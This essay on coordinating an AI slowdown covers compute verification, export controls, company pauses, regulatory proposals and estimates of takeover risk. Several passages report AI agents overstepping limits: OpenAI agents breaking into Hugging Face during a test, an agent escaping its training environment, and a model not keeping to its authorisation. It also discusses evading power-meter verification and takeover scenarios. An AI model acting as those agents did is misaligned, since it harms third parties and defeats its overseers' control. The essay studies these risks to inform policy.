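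Power meters have recently become a more promising way to detect AI training. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a method from sonar to follow this rhythm even as it drifts. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data and wrongly flagged 1% of the sites that were only answering users' requests.

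Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only one, greatly varying how much work the chips did in each cycle, worked well. It hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a whole day the meter still detected at least 87% of the runs. It also meant a developer needed 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computing power for the same result. At the threefold yearly rate, that would set a cheating developer back 7 to 14 months in efficiency.

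These results come from a mathematical model of a data centre, and Kimpson and colleagues have not tested the method on a real one. Other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. Sensors closer to the chips can detect more, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements from a real Nvidia chip. However, a developer would have to let inspectors attach a sensor to every machine.

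Inspectors could check a training workload by asking the developer to save copies of the model at intervals. They could then repeat a few short stretches of the training on a computer that both sides trust and see whether the results match. Inspectors could also record the data moving through a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to do this without a processor that both sides trust. Nobody has yet shown that methods like these can withstand a government determined to cheat.

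In principle, the chips could keep the most accurate records. But a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip in 2020, and manufacturers often can't repair such flaws after selling the hardware. Some designs would also let a regulator switch chips off remotely, which few governments would accept if a rival controlled the switch. Baker and colleagues expect that people could get round both built-in features and external devices until researchers have improved them a lot.

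Developing chips that meter their own calculations may take 18 months to four years, and getting enough of them into use may take another four years. By then, at the threefold rate, a given capability would need less than 1/400 of today's computing power. If governments waited for these chips, far smaller machines might already be dangerous when an agreement came into force. Governments could instead begin with inspections, interviews and power meters, and add better methods later.

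Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside an AI company. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow them. They could notice things no meter would record, such as a manager overruling a failed safety test. But a foreign government might not trust evaluators the company had chosen, and the evaluators might not know about a secret site. Their value would also depend on whether they could report a problem without the company's permission.

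### What export controls have done to China's lag

Governments have already tried to change some of these facts. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. Haydn Belfield, a researcher whom Ansari cites, considers the controls "mostly successful" in limiting the spread of the best chips, although dealers have moved some through other countries.

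The distribution of chips supports him. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the 20.2 million chips to China, or less than 6%. Chinese companies wanted many more and could afford them, so the controls probably explain much of the shortage.

The effect on AI models is much less clear, because Chinese developers are only about seven months behind. At the threefold rate, a developer with half the leader's computing power can match its result after 7.6 months, while one with a tenth needs about two years. The lag is therefore shorter than one would expect from the shortage of chips. Chinese developers can put their chips into a few important models, learn from published research, rent computing power abroad, or train on the answers of American models.

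This doesn't show that the controls failed, since Chinese models might have caught up completely without them. But American companies also had more money and an earlier start, so the lag may not be due to the controls. The US government has tightened and loosened the rules several times, which makes it hard to compare periods with and without controls. There is fairly strong evidence that export controls limited China's supply of chips, but only weak evidence that they added many months to its lag.

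Export controls could also make a later agreement harder to verify, because they give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds, inspectors will no longer be able to track most new chips by watching a few companies outside China. But controls also give the United States something to offer. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could check how a customer uses its chips, the American government could replace some bans on whole countries with narrower rules. China might accept inspections in return for chips, which would be a better bargain than the one Baruch offered the Soviet Union.

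### Paying for better ways to check

Government-funded research has previously made an arms agreement easier to verify. From 1959 the US government spent heavily on seismology, including a worldwide network of instruments, to tell underground nuclear tests from earthquakes. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to ban underground tests above 150 kilotons. The research wasn't the only reason for the agreement, but governments could hardly have relied on such a limit with 1950s instruments.

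AI companies have little reason to fund verification work on their own, because good verification benefits everyone who joins an agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the US defence research agency, fund it instead. They also want pilot projects and teams that try to defeat each verification method. The UK's AI Security Institute has worked with Anthropic on a small trial of confidential safety tests, in which special hardware is meant to keep the model and the test questions secret.

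Research of this kind can progress quickly. In April 2026, Ansari noted that no published study had measured how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training. Kimpson and colleagues published their simulated error rates in October. The next step is to test the method at real data centres. The tests would cost little compared with the data centres themselves, but a company or government would need to give researchers access.

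Public funding of safety research can also reduce how much coordination is needed, if it shortens a company's safety tests enough that the company can finish them before competitors catch up.

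## What AI developers and governments did from 2023 to 2026

AI companies and governments have made many promises about safety since 2023, so AI now has a record that can be compared with those of nuclear weapons and the ozone layer. Promises alone are weak evidence that coordinated decisions matter, because companies often promise what they would have done anyway. A step is stronger evidence if it changed what competition would otherwise have led companies or governments to do.

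### Promises up to early 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no leading company agreed to pause. Elon Musk signed, then launched an AI company, xAI, that July. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April that his company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. This was close to the requested pause, but nothing suggests that the letter was the reason.

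In May 2024, 16 companies made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to state what level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Each company set its own level and judged for itself whether a model had reached it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published such policies, so the commitments mainly affected companies without one, such as Meta and Amazon, which published theirs in early 2025. It is hard to name a model that a company held back because of these commitments.

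Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, when Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The race models would predict something like this, because a developer that keeps a promise to pause regardless of its lead is at a serious disadvantage once rivals are close behind.

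Yet Anthropic apparently held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches article about the company, cites a post in which Amodei said this and that he thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, the company gave up its promise to pause and accepted a delay that reduced its lead within the same few months. Written policies are a poor guide to what companies do, because companies may break them and may also delay models without having promised to.

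### From June to the pauses at OpenAI

In June the US government restricted new models without passing a law. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations.

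This is one of the clearest cases of somebody stopping AI companies from doing what competition favoured. But an informal order gives companies no stable standard to meet, and the government can drop it as quickly as it imposed it. Ramzanali and Lenhart compare such measures to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder. They want Congress to set up an expert agency instead.

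In July a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

In the same month, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for ways to slow AI. Its signatories work for competing companies and include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its science. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped to establish common knowledge. He meant that people at each company would know that their rivals also saw the problem, and that their rivals knew the same about them. This could make a later agreement easier to trust. The statement did not commit anyone to slowing down, and Schulman wanted laboratories to start designing ways to do so before the government got involved.

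OpenAI slowed some of its work after the attack on Hugging Face. In August, Axios reported that the company had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI also temporarily stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. In September, another agent escaped from its closed training environment, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. At the end of that month, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

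No law required OpenAI to accept the costs of its pauses. But a company whose agents have just broken into another firm has to think about lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers, and an agent that ignores its limits is a poor product. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official quoted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), suggests judging AI companies as people judge airlines, partly by how long they have gone without a crash. An airline that has just had a crash may ground its planes out of self-interest. OpenAI's pauses are therefore better evidence that companies respond to visible failures than that they will hold back before one.

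### The September agreement, the accord and the channel to China

Company heads agreed in public for the first time on 12 September. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m., Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay's direction that evening.

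This was more than the 2023 letter had achieved, but none of the four had said how large the slowdown would be. The most definite promise was to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic said it would give them offices, badges, company laptops and the kind of access employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. ABC News reported that Altman also said OpenAI didn't have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

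As a result of Anthropic's promise, METR began reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing its staff in the autumn. In November it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company has little competitive reason to let outsiders publish such a figure. But Mowshowitz says the companies have not given evaluators everything employees can see, in order to protect trade secrets.

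On 29 September several AI companies signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Signing was voluntary, and the accord has no legal force. Amodei welcomed it but warned that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report. A norm on gene editing can fail in the same way, even if 999 laboratories in 1,000 obey it.

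The US government also agreed with China that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't require either to slow down.

Amodei's September essay describes agreements that would do more, the easiest of which would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both countries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Amodei thinks a country would lose little by slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast, and compares this to treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Without such an agreement, he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects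 would overtake them if they slowed down more.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals for slowing AI. Amodei set out five principles for a federal law and described what Anthropic was already doing towards them. The table draws on InfoCom's account and on Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

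| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Reports on models that companies train and use internally, as well as on those they sell | Has begun assessing internal training and use |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by public agencies or licensed outsiders, with power to block a model | Tests models before release, as its main rivals do |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts with access like that of employees | Has worked with evaluators since the autumn |
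| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60–90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing | No training or deployment past set levels of capability unless safety has improved to match | Has delayed its next model and paused general releases of new frontier models |

Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights from theft and to allow more time to improve alignment. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had caused the delay and that it would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January. Smaller-scale research continued in the meantime. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own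 systems and move staff into security. Dozens of technical staff have already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to follow.

### How much a waiting period would slow things down

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control. The wait sets a minimum time between one model and the next, however much AI speeds up development.

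If each generation of AI doubles capability and everything except the wait takes no time, then the length of the wait alone limits how many generations fit into a year.

| Wait after each model | Generations in a year | Growth in capability |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 67 million-fold |
| 60 days | 6 | 64-fold |
| 90 days | 4 | 16-fold |

Training also takes time, so these figures are upper limits, not forecasts. They show that a 14-day wait would hardly restrain a runaway process, but a 90-day wait might. Even 90 days could be less strict than it looks, because a company could keep using its older models to work on the successor during the wait.

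Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait almost absurd. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He now thinks slowing to 85 instead of 50 would have been a fairer comparison. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a small first step, and says Anthropic may lengthen it.

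The rule also exempts safety work. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety or capabilities. The line between the two is often unclear. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably would probably count as alignment research, but it also makes the model better at programming and therefore at building its successor.

### OpenAI's limits without a number

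Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want laboratories to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal gives no figure for the first limit and doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

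OpenAI argues that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. On this view, even if alignment turned out to be easy, people would still have to decide together how capable AI should become.

The company suggests measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model predicts text in small pieces called tokens. If it gives the correct tokens probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, then

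perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the measure but admits that it is hard to compare between laboratories, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a sentence a probability of one in ten billion. If one divides the sentence into 10 tokens and the other into 20, the first has a perplexity of 10 and the second about 3.2, although the second has predicted the sentence no better. A regulator could correct for this by measuring every model per letter of the same text. It would be harder to correct for the gains a model makes by reasoning step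 by step, which perplexity largely misses. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's scores, because the company calculates them with internal code.

OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does. Brockman says monitoring is getting harder because advanced models may do more of their thinking without writing it out.

Both companies want developers to show better safeguards before they pass certain levels, and Amodei welcomed the perplexity scores as a step towards a common measure. They differ mainly on who should decide. OpenAI relies on an agreement between laboratories and gives governments no particular role, whereas Amodei wants a law. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further than either, with a bill to ban superintelligence.

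### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to suit themselves. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, has made this charge against Anthropic for more than a year. In October 2025 he accused Jack Clark, one of its founders, of pursuing a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought that Clark and Amodei were sincere. They probably were, but sincere people can still write rules that happen to help their own company.

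Sacks mainly argues that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of safety rules but start-ups can't. He thinks the rules would be hardest on companies that make many small custom models. Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article on the dispute includes safety advocates' reply that small models can also be dangerous, especially if anyone can download and alter them.

How serious the problem is depends on whom the rules cover. In October 2026 Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft treats any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as a frontier system, and Sacks expected this threshold to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

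On computing power alone, he has a point. An H100 chip that does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 5.6 million hours to reach 10²⁵ operations. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $11 million, which many start-ups could raise. As chips improve, the price will fall further.

But the framework that Anthropic published in June also had a financial test, which Quartz (2026) reported would limit coverage to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. A start-up with $11 million to spend would be far below both thresholds. Whether the rules would shut out newcomers therefore depends largely on whether the bill keeps that test and whether Congress raises the limit on computing power as training becomes cheaper.

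Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which lets people who are harmed sue the company responsible, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Amodei responds in his November essay that he wants both regulation and liability because neither is enough alone. Liability works poorly against the largest risks, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, and after a takeover there would be no court to make it pay.

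The rest of Amodei's answer is in the terms he proposes. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he says a company that follows the new rules should still be liable if it fails to take reasonable care. An established company trying to protect itself would normally ask for the opposite, a single national rule that overrides the states and a promise that compliance protects it from lawsuits. His terms therefore count against the charge, but they don't remove the advantage of size. One of Amodei's critics, the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, also complains that he says a great deal about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would have power over it.

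Some supporters of regulation share the worry. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks President Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no rules, but doesn't want to leave designing them to Anthropic and OpenAI.

In September Sacks dared the two companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know they were only after regulatory capture. Both have since slowed some of their work, so by his own test the charge looks weaker. Its defenders could reply that the delays were too small to prove much.

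### What the companies gave up, and what their rivals did

Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. The leading American companies are also rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that. The delay is probably shorter than Anthropic's lead, like the two weeks of tests in the opening example, so it does not show what Anthropic would do if it needed a year.

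The delay is also hard to check, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pre-training or can see when it starts. Tech Trenches accepts that the company did delay something, since Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But the prospectus described the delay as a risk to investors, and a month later Anthropic was presenting it as an example to the industry.

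Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though part of the rise was probably unrelated to the essay, because index funds had to buy the stock at the end of that day. Still, if a reputation for care attracts investors, customers and staff, a careful company may lose less than its delays suggest. Competition would then produce some of the restraint by itself, as Amodei's Race to the Top predicts. Model weights are also Anthropic's most valuable property, so a purely commercial company might have done some of the same work to protect them from thieves.

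Meanwhile, AI companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. That number needs confirmation from Google, but if it is roughly right, Hassabis's support for pacing in September did not noticeably slow his company's releases. Amodei could fairly say that pacing never meant an end to new models, but it is hard to find a rival that slowed down because Anthropic or OpenAI had.

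Governments had added little regulation by early December. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan reported no new laws and no real enforcement. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic, and Trump has argued that strict rules would help China catch up. The restraint in this period therefore came almost entirely from the companies, though eleven weeks is too short to tell whether Congress will pass a law.

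Little of that restraint was coordinated in the strict sense. Anthropic decided on its delay independently, and OpenAI paused after its own accidents. The nearest thing to a coordinated decision is the promise to admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic made first and OpenAI matched within hours. That promise is also one of the easiest to keep, since it slows no one down. This pattern fits the models in which developers follow a good example when it requires little sacrifice, but not when it requires a slower pace.

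OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In the earlier example of two companies deciding whether to be careful, each had to be more than 75% sure that the other would be careful before care was the better choice. A company that knows nothing about its rivals' standards can hardly be that sure. OpenAI plans to publish its perplexity scores, but this won't help much, because the scores measure how capable its models are, not how carefully it tests them. In some of the race models, information about capability makes the outcome worse. Evaluators who worked inside several companies could tell each one whether the others were keeping their promises, if the companies allowed them to report it.

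## Estimates of how far political will changes the risk

A few people have tried to estimate how much more a stronger effort would achieve than the separate steps AI companies took in 2026. They usually compare levels of *political will*, meaning how much governments and companies are willing to give up to make AI safe, and estimate the risk of AI takeover at each level.

### Greenblatt's five plans

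Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has said that the risk depends a great deal on how hard people try. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five situations, including a Plan E that is not in the title.

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, under a strong international agreement | About 10 years |
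| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, by using up its lead | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that is mostly not interested | Little or none, and limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Under Plan A, governments also keep capability growth slow. Under Plan C, the company has to quickly hand much of the work over to AI systems, using methods that might be crude.

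Greenblatt puts the takeover risk at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. If more effort never turns a good result into a bad one, the possible futures fall into three groups. In 25%, AI does not take over even though almost nobody tries to prevent it. In 7%, AI takes over despite ten years of work and a strong agreement. In the remaining 68%, the outcome depends on how much effort people make.

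The 68% depends on technical facts as well as decisions, because it covers the futures in which alignment is moderately difficult and a serious effort is both necessary and enough. It therefore doesn't show that decisions matter about twice as much as technical facts.

Greenblatt still favours work on the less ambitious plans, which makes sense if a strong agreement is unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Plan A has a 5% chance of happening and Plan C has a 40% chance. A research project that would lower the risk by 4 points under Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.2 points, while one that would do the same under Plan C lowers it by 1.6 points.

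Making an agreement more likely is different from preparing for one. If a campaign raised the chance of Plan A from 5% to 10%, and the added 5% of futures would otherwise have followed Plan E, it would reduce the risk by 3.4 percentage points. That is a larger reduction than either research project would bring, though raising the chance of a major treaty by five points may be far harder than finishing a research project.

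### Estimates from the scenario "AI 2040"

In July 2026 Greenblatt and five others published a more detailed plan, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. It recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries would declare their large purchases of chips, inspect each other's data centres, and make companies publish how they train their models. They would also arrange for any computing power built under the deal to be destroyed if the deal collapsed, so that a new race would start roughly where the old one had stopped.

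Eli Lifland, another of the authors, compared this verified slowdown with four alternatives, assuming that the United States attempted each from early 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports Lifland's estimates and how likely five of the authors thought each option was to actually happen. The table uses names for the plans because the letters in "AI 2040" don't match Greenblatt's earlier ones.

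| Course | Time from automated programming to AI that could take over | Chance of AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified slowdown with China | 6 years | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| Sabotage of Chinese AI projects | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| Domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
| Leading company spends its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
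| Race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that the slowdown is much better than the other four.

The overall takeover risk is about 61% if we take the middle of each range in the last column and leave out other possibilities. If the slowdown were certain, the risk would fall to 28%. This calculation combines one person's estimates of risk with five people's estimates of politics, so it is only a rough guide to what the group believes.

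The smallest step up from a race, in which the leading company spends its lead on safety, lowers the risk by 15 points even though takeoff lasts only about five weeks longer. Going from sabotage to a verified slowdown adds three or four years and lowers the risk by 22 points. Lifland therefore seems to think that how developers use their time matters a great deal, as well as how much they have. Five extra weeks spent on something other than safety would presumably bring little of the benefit.

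These figures also help to compare political and technical work. Each percentage point of probability that moves from the race to the slowdown lowers the overall risk by 0.47 points. Technical work that made the race one point safer would lower the overall risk by 0.25 to 0.5 points, since the authors give the race a 25–50% chance of happening. Making the slowdown one point more likely therefore lowers the risk about as much as making the race one or two points safer. Lifland's estimates don't show which is easier to achieve.

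Lifland cares about more than avoiding takeover. Even with the slowdown, he thinks there is a 30% chance that people keep control of AI but miss a great future, for example because a few of them end up with most of the power. Sabotage gives developers more time than domestic regulation does, but it could also start a war, and he thinks a great future is no more likely with sabotage than with regulation.

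The table has no figures for an indefinite halt, which MIRI prefers. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one of its authors granted that a halt might be better than the slowdown. The main objection to a halt is that it would eventually collapse. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that he might support a halt if he became convinced that deals to maintain one could last for decades.

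### Three answers from people who wrote the same plan

Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even with the slowdown. For what sounds like the same policy, Greenblatt estimates 7% and Lifland 28%. All three worked on "AI 2040", so they presumably know one another's arguments well.

Some of this gap exists because the estimates measure different things. Greenblatt's figure is for his own Plan A of 2025, which assumes strong cooperation and about ten years of extra time. Lifland's is a median over different ways of attempting the slowdown, apparently including attempts that go badly. Kokotajlo may use "catastrophe" to cover more than takeover. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a collection of published estimates, warns that such figures aren't strictly comparable because people differ in what they count as doom, how far ahead they look and what conditions they assume.

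The authors also belong to a small group who expect superintelligence soon and think it would be extremely powerful. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds the whole scenario so implausible that he isn't sure where to start. Someone who puts the risk of takeover in a race at 1% can't think any agreement would lower it by more than one percentage point. The estimated effect of political will therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the forecaster already thought AI was.

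### Success with very little effort

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is more hopeful about futures in which people do little. His *Success without dignity* argues there is a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding takeover even if the groups working on the problem hardly grow in size or influence. In two stories he had written earlier, AI goes well only after a leading company and a monitoring organisation make many good choices.

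That could happen if alignment is near the easy end of Olah's scale, where fairly ordinary training and testing are enough. Greenblatt's and Lifland's estimates are consistent with this, since both give people a 25% chance of avoiding takeover in the worst case they consider, which many would call nontrivial.

Karnofsky's argument is compatible with political will having a large effect on the risk. It mainly counts against despair and the idea that work is worthless unless it leads to a treaty. A safety team that can't slow its company down may still determine the outcome if alignment turns out to be only slightly harder than the company assumed.

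### Two endings and about a hundred games

The AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, "AI 2027" (April 2025), has two endings that depend on a single decision. Late in 2027, a committee of company executives and government officials sees evidence that the company's best AI system is misaligned. In one ending, the committee keeps using the system, AI takes over, and humanity dies. In the other, the committee slows down, switches to models that are easier to monitor, and eventually gets a superintelligence that does what it wants, which leaves a very small group with enormous power.

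Lifland's later estimates imply that the committee's decision reduces the takeover risk by much less than the two endings of "AI 2027" might suggest. He gives the race a 75% chance of takeover and the course in which the leading company spends its lead a 60% chance. According to Hamamoto, that second course eventually joins up with the slowdown ending, so on Lifland's figures the committee's choice would remove about 15 percentage points of risk. The endings alone might suggest that it removes nearly all of it, but as Mowshowitz points out, "AI 2027" makes the slowdown turn out well to show that this is possible in theory.

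Kokotajlo and his colleagues have also run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Most began a few months before AI could automate AI research. The players usually raced, and by the end the AI systems could easily have taken over if they were misaligned. About ten exercises began with the United States and China already wanting a slowdown, and these went much better on average.

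Some of the games went badly. In about two of them, governments limited computing power without finding out what developers did with it. Researchers made little progress on alignment because few could work with the AI systems. Then a new American administration removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In another game, the AI systems were aligned, but the American president used them to become a dictator.

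Two failures in ten games would be weak evidence even if the games were a fair sample of real futures, because the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. They aren't a fair sample, since the person playing the AI systems decides whether those systems are aligned. The games are more useful for finding ways a plan can fail. For example, few people would have guessed in advance that limiting computing power too bluntly could waste the time it gained.

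### Futures with more political will differ in other ways

Suppose governments usually agree to slow AI down only after clear warnings, such as researchers catching a system trying to escape. Those warnings would also help researchers understand the problem, so futures with an agreement would be safer partly because of the warnings. A forecaster who simply compared futures with and without an agreement would give the agreement too much credit. This is *confounding*, in which a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the result.

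An invented example shows how large the error can be. Half of all futures have clear warnings and half don't, and an agreement lowers the takeover risk by 10 percentage points in both halves.

| | Chance of an agreement | Risk with an agreement | Risk without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear warnings | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| No clear warnings | 10% | 60% | 70% |
| All futures together | 35% | 26% | 58% |

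In the bottom row, the agreement seems to lower the risk by 32 points, more than three times its real effect, because most of the futures with an agreement also had clear warnings and most of those without an agreement did not.

The error can also go the other way. In three or four of the exercises Kokotajlo describes, the great powers agreed to shut down most data centres because a rogue AI had already escaped and was hiding on the internet. A future like that has a strong agreement but is also unusually dangerous, so it makes agreements look less useful than they are. It isn't obvious which error is larger.

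Competence causes a similar problem. Kokotajlo thinks the slowdown would most likely fail because regulators wrongly approved a dangerous system. Countries that can negotiate a verified deal probably have better regulators than countries that can't, so some of the safety in those futures comes from the regulators rather than the deal. If an incompetent government signed the same deal under public pressure, the benefit might be much smaller.

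The effect of a slowdown also depends on when it starts. "AI 2040" assumes that, without a slowdown, AI research would become fully automatic in 2030, a year after the plan begins. But Kokotajlo himself thinks there is about an even chance of this happening by the end of 2028. If it does, a slowdown that starts in 2029 would come after the acceleration it was meant to prevent, and Lifland's 28% may be much too low. Partly for this reason, Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to match it.

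Greenblatt's figures seem more exposed to confounding than Lifland's, because he defines his situations by how much political will exists. Lifland asks what would happen if the United States attempted a given course of action starting on a given date, which is closer to the question a government faces. But he still has to imagine what kind of country would attempt it.

### What a better estimate would need

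The two endings of "AI 2027" have one advantage over both sets of numbers because they share the same events up to the committee's decision. Differences in the warnings or the people involved therefore can't explain why the results differ. Forecasters could use the same design without choosing the result in advance, by imagining a close vote on an agreement and estimating the takeover risk if it passes by one vote and if it fails by one.

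Forecasters should estimate the effect of an agreement separately for easy, moderate and hard alignment. One forecaster may think an agreement achieves little because alignment is easy, and another because alignment is nearly impossible. Both might say that an agreement lowers the risk by 5 points, but both should become much more interested in one if they saw new evidence that alignment was moderately hard. A single overall figure hides this, much as the variance shares did in the earlier example.

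The forecasters should also include people who doubt that superintelligence is near, and each should say how long an agreement would have to last. Nobody can score their forecasts of the final result in time to be useful, but they could also answer questions that will be settled within a year or two. For example, if a law forces companies to delay a model by 90 days, will they put more staff on safety, and will they find serious faults they had missed? Forecasters who do well on such questions would deserve somewhat more trust on the final result.

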